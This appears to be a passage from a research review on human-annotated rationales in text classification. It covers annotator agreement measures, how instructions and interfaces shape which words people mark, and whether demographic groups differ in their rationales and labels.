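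| Toxic posts, 2025 dataset | 3 | α 0.55 | α 0.56 | *Something Just Like TRuST* |
| Hateful and offensive posts in English | 2–3 | α 0.49 | α 0.42 | Muscato and colleagues |
| Toxic comments, 87-post sample | 5 | κ 0.48 | not reported | Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2022) |
| Guilt in crime stories | not reported | α 0.16 and 0.08 | not reported | *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt* |

Small differences in this table mean little, because some studies count words while others count characters or whole sentences, and some used very few texts. In *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, James recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing where annotators disagree. The choice of measure alone can change the score a lot. *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews* (2020), in which annotators marked the arguments in reviews of scientific papers, reports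 an alpha of 0.86 for the labels of overlapping passages and 0.57 when the length of the overlap also counts.

Published agreement figures can also mislead. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) notes that HateXplain's creators reported no agreement figure for the marked words. Their alpha of 0.46 was for the labels, but *Learning to Explain* (2026) repeats it as the agreement on rationales. *Learning to Explain* also reports an alpha of 0.84 for the sentiment of short texts, but there two people were checking rationales written by a language model. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) warns that, in grammatical annotation, agreement estimates are biased when both annotators start from the same automatic suggestion. Two people who each accept most of a model's marks will agree with each other even if they would have marked quite different words without them.

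### Agreement on the label and agreement on the reasons

Three of the datasets have alpha coefficients for both labels and rationales, and they rank in the same order on both. Alpha is 0.42, 0.56 and 0.75 for labels, and 0.49, 0.55 and 0.62 for rationales. This is weak evidence of a link, because there are only three datasets and they differ in language, annotators and method. Even within one dataset, the two numbers may cover different texts. HateXplain's annotators marked words only in posts judged hateful or offensive, while the label figure also covers posts judged normal. In HateBRXplain, the label figure matches one that Salles and colleagues attribute to the older dataset they took their comments from.

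The 87 toxic posts are a better comparison, because the same people judged and marked all of them. In the 31 posts that all five annotators called toxic, the average kappa for the marked words was 0.65. In the 51 that a majority called toxic, it was 0.55, which implies an average of about 0.40 for the 20 that were not unanimous. Part of the drop is automatic, because an annotator who thinks a post is harmless marks nothing, and the kappa between an empty rationale and any other is 0. But kappa was still only 0.65 when everyone agreed on the label, so much of the variation in rationales does not come from disagreement about the label.

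Some of the disagreement over words comes from people choosing different reasons. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators saw 201 sentence pairs with the correct label and a written explanation, and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. With the reason already chosen, they mostly agreed on the words, with an average IoU of 0.89. Their IoU with the dataset's original highlights was lower, at 0.66 and 0.71, so people can still mark different words for the same reason.

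Agreement only partly follows how subjective the task is. Kraus and Kroll describe a scale that runs from things anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, to judgements that draw on personal beliefs, such as whether a text is sexist. The ends of the table fit this scale, with fact-checking at the top and judgements of guilt at the bottom, but the middle fits less well. Questions about Wikipedia articles have factual answers, yet agreement on them was lower than on film reviews. The articles are long, averaging about 3,600 tokens (words or word fragments), and may state the answer in several places. Subjectivity also doesn't easily explain the high agreement on toxic Urdu posts. Perhaps many of the posts contained obvious insults, or the annotators had learned a strict convention.

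### Human agreement as a reference point for models

A token-F1 as low as 0.6 may be the best anyone could achieve against one annotator's rationale. A natural reference point for a model's score is the score other people get against the same rationale. Someone who understands the text perfectly still can't know that this annotator tends to mark the noun along with the insult. We should hardly expect a model to agree with the annotator more than other people do, unless it has learned that annotator's habits.

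To interpret an agreement score, we also need to know what random marking would score. In HateBRXplain, Salles and colleagues count two marked passages as a match if their IoU is at least 0.5. The two annotators have an F1 of 0.72 on this measure, but random marks of the same lengths reach 0.57 because the annotators often marked a large part of a short comment. A model that scored 0.65 would be about halfway between random marking and human agreement.

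Models can exceed human agreement without having better reasons. One of the Brazilian annotators marked 7.7 tokens per comment on average and the other 5.1. Even if the shorter rationale always lay inside the longer one, the token-F1 for rationales of these lengths would be only 0.80. A model trained on the first annotator's marks could match them better than the second annotator does simply by learning to mark longer phrases.

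A model can also do well by predicting the majority. In the example with three annotators, a model that marked only "dull" and "awful" would have an average token-F1 of 0.78 with the three people, who average only 0.58 with each other. This may also have happened in the 2021 toxicity competition, where the best system scored an F1 of 0.71 against the majority's marks, while the kappa between individual annotators was around 0.6. The annotators' F1 with each other should be close to their kappa, because toxic passages made up only about 4% of the text. However, the competition also gave a full score for predicting nothing where the gold rationale was empty, which complicates the comparison. Comparing each annotator with the majority of the others would give a fairer human score.

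A model's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with each other on the same texts, since agreement can vary a lot between texts. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) asked language models to pick out the words behind their own answers. On English data, kappa between these words and the averaged human rationales was mostly 0.4 to 0.6, close to the agreement between people on some tasks. But in another dataset it ranged from 0.12–0.17 for one article to 0.21–0.48 for another. If people also disagree about the first article, we can learn little about the models from their low scores on it.

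### Why one figure cannot separate error from real difference

Kappa can be the same for a team that needs more careful annotators and a team with a real dispute. In two hypothetical teams, each member marks half of the words in a text. Everyone in the first team has the same view of which words are right, but each person gets about 15% of the words wrong at random. In the second team, nobody makes mistakes, but two equally large camps disagree about half of the words. In both teams, two members picked at random agree on about 75% of the words on average, and kappa is 0.5.

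Real datasets probably contain both. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a model had disagreed with the dataset's label. They found problems with 335 of the labels, including "normal" posts that insulted people for their identity. Some of these are surely mistakes. But the researchers looked only at the model's apparent errors, and some of the problems concern the boundary between offensive and hateful posts, which the researchers may have drawn differently from the annotators. They also reviewed only the labels, so their findings are weak evidence about mistakes in the marked words.

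Asking people to repeat the task would tell the two imaginary teams apart. Members of the careless team would make new mistakes and agree with their own earlier marks at a kappa of about 0.5, while members of the divided team would repeat their marks exactly. If the divided team had several annotators from each camp, kappa would also be 1 within each camp and 0 between them. One annotator per group is not enough, because any difference between them might be personal. ToxiSpanSE used one man and one woman to diversify its annotators. HateBRXplain used two women, one Black and one White, and the difference in how much they marked could be just a personal habit.

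Repeat annotations also allow the variance to be split into three parts. If everyone marks the same share of words, kappa between people is roughly the share of the variance common to all annotators, which arises because everyone tends to mark certain words. Kappa between two attempts by the same person also includes that person's stable preferences. Subtracting the first kappa from the second gives the share due to stable personal differences, and subtracting the second from 1 gives the share that changes between occasions. Suppose HateXplain's annotators, whose alpha was 0.49, had repeated the task and agreed with their own earlier marks at 0.80. About 49% of the variance would then be common to everyone, 31% would be stable personal difference, and 20% would change between occasions.

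Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for labels in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. In their basic model, an observed label is the sum of the true label and three kinds of error:

label = true label + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + noise of the occasion

Another version lets the true label differ between annotators and adds a component for how their views align. Chew and colleagues applied the framework to VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence for every component. If the framework were applied to rationales, each item would be a single word in its context.

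A consistent disagreement between annotators is not always legitimate. In one illustration, someone without medical knowledge twice labels a true claim about vitamin D as false. A test based only on whether annotators repeat their labels would put this error in the same category as a considered difference in values.

Some stable habits are visible even when no one annotates the same text twice, because they recur across many texts. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that one of VariErr's annotators chose "neutral" more often than the other three. Individual reactions to particular texts are harder to identify, and *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that they may explain more of the variation in labels than the annotators' characteristics or the texts alone. If someone marks "gore" in one review, we cannot tell whether they object to gore or selected the word by accident until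 they annotate the review again.

### When the same person annotates twice

Few studies test whether annotators agree with themselves, and none seems to have had people mark rationales for the same texts twice under the same instructions. Related tasks give mixed results. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale, and showed them some pairs again after a delay. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point, while alpha between people was 0.33 to 0.61. This suggests that each person's judgement is stable, but one point is not a small difference on a five-point scale, and the two figures are on different scales.

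In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators sorted errors in descriptions of video clips into categories, then repeated some of the work. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for English phrases in the Italian text but only 0.19 for missing names. Because kappa can be this low even when the same annotators repeat the work, a low kappa between two people would be poor evidence that they see the matter differently.

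The study closest to work on rationales may be *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026). One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions, even though the expert had designed the categories. Many of the changes followed a pattern in which the same function started one step earlier or later in the next reading.

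A single reader produced all of those labels. Had they come from two people, the differences could easily have been mistaken for different interpretations of the myths. The reader was also dividing up a whole text, which is a different task from picking out the words that justify a label.

*Sentence, Phrase, and Triple Annotations to Build a Knowledge Graph* (2020) comes closer to picking out words. A single annotator marked the sentences and phrases that described the contributions of scientific papers, and later went over them again. The two sentence selections agreed at 67.92%, and agreement on phrases was lower. But the second pass was partly a revision in which the annotator added sentences and then had to mark new phrases in them. This accounts for much of the disagreement, so even this study does not show how often people change their minds about the same words.

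## Experiments that change how rationales are collected

Annotators may mark different words because researchers asked them for different things. An experiment can test this by giving the same texts to similar people with different instructions. Chiang and Lee ran such an experiment in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), after finding that none of the seven ERASER datasets came with both detailed instructions and a description of the annotators' qualifications.

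The researchers took 100 short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset and 100 multiple-choice commonsense questions from the CoS-E dataset, choosing items with a correct and fairly obvious answer. Their annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. For each text, three workers saw the correct answer and marked every word 1 if it was important and 0 if it was not.

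The quality of the workers greatly affected the annotations. Mechanical Turk records how many of a worker's past tasks clients approved. Among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations were empty, compared with about 1.7% among those above 95%, although Chiang and Lee had warned in the instructions that they would reject empty annotations. But every group, including workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification, had some who marked only the first word or scattered their marks over punctuation and words like "the". This variation is error, and two such workers can easily form the majority among three annotators.

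To compare instructions, Chiang and Lee therefore picked workers by hand, based on trial tasks. They tried not to favour any one style of marking, but their own idea of a valid annotation must have influenced their choices.

### Seven sets of instructions

Four of the instructions were vague requests to mark either "words" or "parts" of the text that either "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more added examples to one of these wordings, one with short passages marked and the other with long ones. The last instruction was to mark a word if removing it would lower your confidence in the answer.

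The table shows how much of the text workers marked. For the film reviews, the last two columns show the agreement (kappa) between the workers' marks and each of two attribution methods.

| Instruction | Words marked, film reviews | Words marked, questions | Integrated Gradients | Smooth Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
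| Parts that support it | 32% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Short examples | 36% | 33% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Long examples | 45% | 38% | 0.34 | 0.41 |

On the film reviews, the removal test gave the shortest rationales and the highest agreement between workers. Examples changed how much people marked but, to Chiang and Lee's surprise, did not make them agree more. Changing "words" to "parts" had no consistent effect.

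The removal test also gave the shortest rationales for the commonsense questions, but most of the other results did not carry over. Agreement on these questions was fairly high anyway. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the questions are shorter and people share common sense more than tastes in film. The second explanation seems doubtful, since the workers had to find the reviewer's reasons, so their own taste should not have mattered much.

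The choice of instruction could change which attribution method looked best. Integrated Gradients beat Smooth Gradient by 0.05 with the removal test but lost by 0.07 with long examples. A third method, which uses the plain gradient, came first under two of the other wordings. The instruction changed the human marks, and therefore k, the number of words each method could pick, but not the model or its attribution scores.

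Some results held under all seven wordings of the instructions. LIME and Occlusion, which hides one word at a time and measures the effect on the model, always took the bottom two places. Occlusion's low rank is odd because people are asked in the removal test to imagine almost exactly what Occlusion does. On the commonsense questions, the plain gradient and Smooth Gradient were always far ahead of the other methods, but the model answered only 48.5% of those questions correctly, so there was less good reasoning to find.

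Many of the gaps between methods are only 0.01 or 0.02, which could easily be chance with 100 texts. The scores are also inflated because Chiang and Lee compared each method with whichever of the three workers it matched best. The model was BERT, already old in 2022. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem they illustrate does not depend on the model.

### A larger experiment with smaller effects

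Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, independently ran a similar experiment in which 332 people labelled the same ten film reviews and marked their reasons. It is the best available check on Chiang and Lee, and the wording of the instructions had a much weaker effect in it. One group had to select "ALL" words and phrases that suggested the label, another only "the most important" ones, and a third had to aim for 10% to 20% of the words. Across six such instructions, the typical participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the text, and the differences were not statistically significant.

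People also tended to mark the same words whichever instruction they received. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many of 18 people in each group marked each word, and the counts for any two groups had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.95. When they drew only three people from each group, the correlation fell to between 0.56 and 0.65. With three annotators per text, differences between people can therefore look like effects of the wording. Chiang and Lee had three per text, but the removal test probably did shorten rationales, because they averaged over 100 texts and found the effect in both of their datasets.

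The interface made more difference than the wording of the instructions. When participants had to click each word instead of dragging the mouse across a phrase, the share of the text they marked fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. In one review, all 18 people in each group marked "worst". Nine of those who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen", compared with three of those who had to click. When the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases", only one did, and alpha for all ten reviews was 0.38 instead of 0.29. Participants who had to click probably left out "movie I have seen" because marking it took four more clicks, not because they had a different view of why the review was negative.

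Even with the same instruction and interface, people marked very different amounts of text. In one group, a quarter of the participants marked less than 8.8% of the text and another quarter marked more than 18.2%. Alpha for the marked text was around 0.3 in most conditions, although the participants agreed almost perfectly on the labels.

Nobody seems to have rerun these comparisons since. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues reused the removal test in 2023 for one of their datasets, but did not compare it with other wordings. A 2024 survey by Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, still cites the two 2022 experiments as showing that instructions "greatly affect" the form and completeness of rationales. That is a fair summary of Chiang and Lee, but in the other experiment the effect came mostly from the interface.

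### All the evidence or only enough

Researchers can ask annotators for everything in a text that supports the label or only for enough to justify it. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that researchers explicitly asked for everything in very few studies.

DeYoung and colleagues had new annotators mark all the evidence in some texts that already had rationales. The share of text marked rose from 7.45% to 19.10% in film reviews and from 1.38% to 4.47% in reports of clinical trials. These figures overstate the effect of asking for all the evidence, because the annotators and the samples of texts changed too. In the clinical trial reports, the number of marked passages per question rose from 1.3 to 5 while their average length fell slightly, as one would expect from people looking for more evidence. In the film reviews, the passages also became nearly twice as long, from 6.6 to 12.8 tokens. Asking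 for more evidence does not explain this increase in length, but the new annotators may have preferred longer phrases.

The difference matters for scoring because many attribution methods assign a score to every word that influenced the model. Suppose a review contains six words that each support the label, an annotator marks two of them, and a model relies on all six. The model's recall is 1, but its precision is 1/3 and its token-F1 is 0.5. It would score 1 on all three measures if the annotator had marked all six words. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 explanation datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) conclude that incomplete human rationales are not a fair standard for scoring models that must report all their evidence.

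They think a rationale can be valid without being complete. Completeness makes the comparison with a model fair, but they warn researchers not to mistake such a requirement for a property of every good explanation. Requiring completeness also would not help with labels that rest on an absence. For example, a comment may be harmless because it contains no insult, which leaves annotators nothing to mark.

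### Who chooses the label

Researchers often supply the label and ask annotators to explain it. Wiegreffe and Marasović object that an annotator who doubts the label can offer only a hypothesis or a guess. They would prefer the same person to provide both the label and the rationale, as would Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*. If that is impractical, researchers can at least ask annotators whether they agree with the label.

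Annotators may agree less about which words matter when they also choose the label. In *ER-Test* (2022), the average overlap between annotators' rationales was 0.78 when they only marked words, presumably for a label they were given, and 0.66 when they also picked the label. People who pick different labels will naturally mark different words, so the first figure may be higher partly because the procedure hid disagreement about the label.

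People can also find reasons for a label they reject. Sullivan and colleagues asked some participants to mark whatever might suggest the opposite of the label they had chosen, and the typical participant marked another 3.5% to 4.8% of the text. In two of the three groups that did this, more than 70% of people marked the same word for both labels at least once. For example, "not very interesting" counts against a film, but "interesting" alone could count in its favour. If people can find reasons for a label they have just rejected, they can surely find them for a wrong label that a researcher gives them, and their marks would look like any other rationale.

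### Letting another reader check the words

Researchers can reward annotators for marking words that prove useful, instead of specifying more closely what to mark. In *PALRACE* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 179 Chinese students read English passages, each with one comprehension question, and marked up to five words relevant to the answer. They did not see the four answer options at this stage. At least 26 students marked each passage.

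A week or more later, the students had to answer the questions using only the marked words, with every letter in the rest of the passage replaced by a "z". They saw their own marks for half the questions and a partner's for the other half. They knew when marking the words that they would earn a bonus for correct answers. They chose the right option 73.41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

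On questions about a specific fact, cause or inference, students did about as well with the marked words as with the whole passage. On questions about facts, for example, one group scored 79% with the marked words and a separate group scored 79% with the whole passage. Zou and colleagues conclude that the marked words are sufficient. But on questions about a passage's theme, best title or purpose, accuracy was 9 to 14 percentage points lower with the marked words. Perhaps no five words can convey a whole passage. The average also includes people's own marks, which they may have partly remembered.

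Some rationales fail this kind of test. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, showed people only the words a model had selected from a film review and asked them to guess the sentiment. Participants were right 61% of the time when they saw 10% of the text, slightly less often than with randomly chosen words (63%). Accuracy levelled off only when they could see about 40%.

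The test checks an annotator's marked words without relying on agreement with other annotators. If a stranger cannot answer from those words, they are not enough, however many people marked them. But different sets of words can pass the test, so Zou and colleagues still needed a vote to get a single rationale for each passage, and kept the five most popular words.

### When annotators see suggested reasons

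People increasingly check reasons written by a language model instead of finding their own, as the annotators in *Learning to Explain* did. Their agreement means less the more easily a suggestion sways them.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested this with 100 commonsense questions. For each question, they took the correct answer and one wrong answer and had the language model GPT-4o write arguments for and against each. They then collected 3,000 ratings of the answers' plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions were about everyday matters, such as where somebody without a car might listen to the radio in private, so the raters needed little help from a model to judge the answers.

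The arguments still influenced them. In one of the two sets of questions, correct answers averaged 3.84 with a supporting argument and 2.72 with an opposing one, while wrong answers averaged 2.81 and 1.85. In the other set, the gap was 0.63 for correct answers and 0.90 for wrong ones.

Palta and colleagues also compared these ratings with ones from an earlier study, whose raters had seen no argument. Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. The researchers suggest that an argument for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. Some of the change may be due to the different raters, however. Comparing supporting with opposing arguments avoids this problem, and the effect there is large.

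The raters judged answers and did not mark words, so the experiment only suggests what would happen with rationales. But which words to mark is often less clear than where to listen to the radio, and unsure annotators have more reason to accept a suggestion. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having people edit or judge existing explanations because this catches bad ones, and it probably does improve quality. A project that uses this method should still have some annotators work without suggestions, or its agreement figure will partly measure how persuasive the suggestions were.

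### Error removed or a question settled by convention

When annotators agree more after researchers make their instructions more precise, the researchers usually say that the data have improved. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a dataset of hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English, agreement was 61% to 80% in the first rounds of marking, despite detailed guidelines. Agreement rose after the researchers held further guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the data again. The researchers correctly call this an improvement in reliability, but it may have happened because the annotators stopped making mistakes or because they learned which of several defensible answers the researchers wanted.

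Some evidence indicates that precise instructions remove error. Chiang and Lee report that workers given the removal test tended to mark a subset of the words that others marked under vaguer instructions. This suggests that the test picked out reasons people already recognised rather than replacing them with the researchers' own.

But precise instructions can also create agreement where there was no error to remove. For example, e-SNLI, an ERASER dataset, let annotators mark words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) quotes the dataset's creators, who believed that such rules put annotators "into the correct mindset". The rules also raise agreement automatically. Suppose each sentence has eight words, and two annotators each pick two words at random from the second. Their kappa over all 16 words would average about 0.14,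 because they always agree to leave the first sentence unmarked.

The evidence from film reviews suggests that some disagreements about rationales are mistakes and others are matters of convention. Almost everyone marks "worst" under any instruction, and someone who leaves it out has probably made a mistake. Whether people also mark "movie I have seen" depends on the instruction and even on how they select text with the mouse, so a rule that settles it is a convention. Laboratories need such conventions to compare their scores, but a model that breaks one has not relied on a bad reason.

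For data like *X-MuTeST*'s, researchers could test whether the extra guidance removed annotators' errors or only taught them a convention. They could show outsiders only the words marked before or after the guidance and ask them for the label. If the outsiders do better with the later marks, the guidance probably removed errors. If they do equally well with both, the annotators may only have learned a convention.

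## Comparisons between demographic groups

If annotators mark different words because they have different values or understand a concept differently, people with similar backgrounds may mark similar words. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues tested this by collecting rationales from six groups of annotators. They believe their data are the first human rationales published with the annotators' demographics.

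The groups combined two age bands, under 36 and over 37, with three ethnic categories: Black/African American, Latino/Hispanic and White/Caucasian. The texts were 480 sentences from customer reviews (the DynaSent dataset), 263 sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and 500 commonsense questions (CoS-E). One person from each group annotated each text, and each person annotated about ten texts. After exclusions, the data contained 7,458 annotations from 744 people.

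Annotators chose the label themselves and then marked their reasons. For the reviews, they marked all the words they saw as evidence. For the questions, the researchers used the removal test from Chiang and Lee's experiment. The researchers compared rationales only where all six groups had chosen the same label. That left 209 sentences from customer reviews, 152 from film reviews and 161 questions, which together made up 42% of the texts. This made the comparison fairer but probably removed many of the texts on which people's values differ most.

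The researchers compared each group's rationales with ones drawn at random from the other five groups to see how typical each group was. On both kinds of review, young Black annotators' rationales differed most from those of the other groups, while white annotators' rationales were generally closer to the others. On the commonsense questions, young Black annotators' rationales did not stand out.

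The researchers then compared each group's rationales with those of 16 models, all BERT or similar models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) for each task. They extracted the model rationales with two attribution methods, which often disagree. On the reviews, the models matched older annotators better than young annotators of the same ethnicity, except that they matched young white annotators better than older white annotators on the film reviews. Averaged over the models, token-F1 was 0.29, and the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054.

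Larger models labelled texts more accurately but mostly matched human rationales less well. With one attribution method, their match was worse in all three datasets. With the other, it was clearly worse only for the customer reviews, and it was better for the commonsense questions. The gap between groups did not depend on model size. A model that matched a group's labels did not necessarily match that group's rationales.

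These models are from an earlier generation, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between groups with current large language models. The results are therefore weak evidence about whose reasons today's systems match. The human rationales are more useful today because they don't depend on the model.

### Rationales and fairness

Researchers who study the fairness of language models usually ask whether a model is equally accurate for different groups. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a model could be equally accurate for everyone while relying on words that only some groups regard as reasons. If models that are right for the right reasons generalise better, they argue, a model that relies on only some groups' reasons is likely to be less robust for the others. They therefore measure unfairness as the gap in token-F1 between the groups whose reasons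 the model matches best and worst.

The argument assumes that a model works better for a group when it matches that group's rationales, but the study did not test this. All six groups read the same reviews and agreed on the labels, so a model's accuracy on those reviews is the same for every group, even if it relies on the words older people marked. A direct test would use new reviews written by members of each group and check whether accuracy drops most on reviews by the groups whose rationales the model matches least.

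The case is stronger when people have to use the explanations. Suppose a moderation tool highlights the words that led it to flag a post. If the highlights match some moderators' reasons better than others', the tool will be less convincing or less useful to those others, even if it is equally accurate on everybody's posts.

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, compare the groups targeted by posts in HateXplain, such as women, Muslims and refugees, rather than groups of annotators. They average the AUPRC between model and human rationales for each group, and measure unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups. They found that making a model's predictions fairer did not by itself remove this gap, but that training the model on human rationales while hiding the target group from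 it reduced the gap substantially.

But this measure compares the model with a single human rationale for each post, so it could be zero, meaning perfectly fair, even if most members of a targeted group would have marked different words.

### How much each group marked

The groups marked different amounts of text, which could explain much of the gap between them. The table gives the average share of words that each group marked.

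| Group | Customer reviews | Film reviews | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, older | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| Black, young | 32.5% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Latino, older | 31.5% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Latino, young | 29.8% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| White, older | 34.7% | 29.1% | 33.3% |
| White, young | 29.1% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

Token-F1 tends to be higher for groups that mark more words, even when a model picks words at random. If a group marks a share p of the words, a random choice of words has an expected precision of p. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let the model choose as many words as the group marked on average, so a random choice would also have an expected recall, and therefore a token-F1, of about p. On the film reviews, random words would score about 0.33 against young white annotators and 0.25 against young Black annotators. This 0.08 gap is larger than the average gap of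 0.054 between the best- and worst-matched groups.

The models' agreement with each group follows the same pattern. On the reviews, in all six comparisons between older and young annotators of the same ethnicity, the models better matched the group that had marked more words, which in one case was the young group. On the commonsense questions, where the groups marked similar amounts, the models did not match any group much better than another.

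The average token-F1 of 0.29 is about what randomly chosen words would score, since the groups marked roughly 30% of the text. Some models did better, and the best reached 0.36. But when scores are this close to chance, a gap of 0.05 between groups is weak evidence that a model shares one group's reasons. Calculating kappa would show whether any of the gap remains after correcting for chance agreement.

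The number of words marked cannot explain all the differences between the human annotators. On the customer reviews, young Black annotators marked slightly more than the average share of words, but their choices still differed the most from the others'.

A difference in length may also come from a few individuals. Sullivan and colleagues found that people given the same instruction marked very different amounts of text. If the share of words that individuals mark had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the average for 26 people (the number in each group for the film reviews) would have a standard error of 12/√26, or about 2.4 points. The highest and lowest of six such averages would differ by about 6 points by chance alone, compared with the actual difference of 7.6 points.

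### Separating a group from its members

Only one person from each group annotated any single text, so a difference between groups on that text could just reflect a personal habit. Averaging over many texts helps because more people contribute, but the film reviews still had only 26 people per group. The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 69% of the young white annotators of film reviews and 31% of the young Latino ones.

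The researchers replaced many people who gave them a different ethnicity from the one they had given the recruitment site. They excluded 185 people for this or other reasons, including 141 from the two Latino groups. That was 36% of the recruits in those groups, compared with 8% in the other four. Many of those excluded from the Latino groups described themselves as white, which the researchers point out is not necessarily an error, since people can identify with more than one ethnicity. The exclusions made the categories clearer, but the remaining Latino annotators may be less typical of the people the category is meant to describe.

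A better test compares agreement within a group to agreement between that group and everyone else. Suppose young Black annotators agree with other people at an alpha of 0.40. If they agree with each other at 0.60, they share a way of marking that others lack. If they agree with each other at only 0.40, they have no shared view, and the group may just contain more varied or less careful annotators. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases, because no two members of a group in their final data marked the same text.

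Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this comparison into a measure called the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

In the example, the index is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 in the first case and 0.40/0.40 = 1 in the second. An index below 1 means members agree more with outsiders than with each other.

Any group of people will differ a little from the rest by chance, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also run a permutation test. They keep each person's annotations together but shuffle the demographic profiles among people, then recalculate the index, and repeat this many times. If only 1% of the shuffled groups have an index as extreme as the real group's, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test has to shuffle people rather than single annotations because one person's annotations tend to resemble each other,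 so they are not independent evidence about that person's group.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues repeated their comparison 20 times, changing only which of the other groups was randomly drawn to supply the second rationale. Each group kept the same members, so the variation between draws does not show how much the results depend on who happened to be in each group.

Researchers could still run part of the test on the published data. They could repeatedly shuffle the annotators of film reviews into six random groups of 26, find the group that agrees least with the others, and check how often its agreement is as low as that of the young Black annotators. They would need to use the group that agrees least in each shuffle because nobody had predicted which real group would stand out.

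### Do demographics explain the labels?

Researchers have far more evidence on whether demographic groups differ in their labels than on whether they differ in their rationales, and they disagree about what it shows. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts, then measured their beliefs with questionnaires. Black annotators rated the five anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, averaging 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Beliefs were much more strongly associated with the ratings. The correlation between offensiveness ratings and a scale of racist beliefs was −0.51, which corresponds to 26% of the variance in people's average ratings. Given the size of the two groups, the difference between Black and white annotators corresponds to about 1%.

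Some of that correlation is expected, however, because the scale and the posts overlap in content. The scale measures beliefs such as the denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism is not a big problem. Somebody who agrees with that post will probably score high on the scale and not find the post offensive. In a second study with 571 posts and fewer ratings of each, the association with racist beliefs was weaker but still present.

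In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing someone's demographic group helps to predict their answers. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. The researchers trained models to predict how each of 5,002 people would rate comments for toxicity. Some models had an extra component for each demographic group, and others had the same components but with people assigned to the groups at random. The models with real groups predicted ratings no better than those with random groups. For women, for example, the F1 score was 62.25 with real gender groups, 62.41 with random groups and 62.23 with no groups.

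Groups may still differ despite this result. The models had already learned from each person's own ratings, and a person's gender may add little information once we know how they rated 20 other comments. The researchers acknowledge that group membership can be useful when nothing else is known about a person.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 to predict individual annotators' ratings on five tasks, including politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. Adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions for annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, but made almost no difference for new annotators. The improvement came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, so the model had probably used the combination to identify them as individuals. For example, if only one annotator is a Latina aged 40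 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her.

Groups can differ on average even when knowing a rater's group doesn't help predict that rater's judgment. Suppose 60% of women and 52% of men call a comment toxic. With enough raters, the difference will be statistically significant, but the best guess for any individual man or woman is still "toxic".

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) offers another explanation for such failures. It argues that most models have trouble learning differences between groups because they feed demographics into a shared network with no separate component for how a group reasons. This explains the Llama 3 result better than the 2023 one, because the 2023 models did have separate components for each group.

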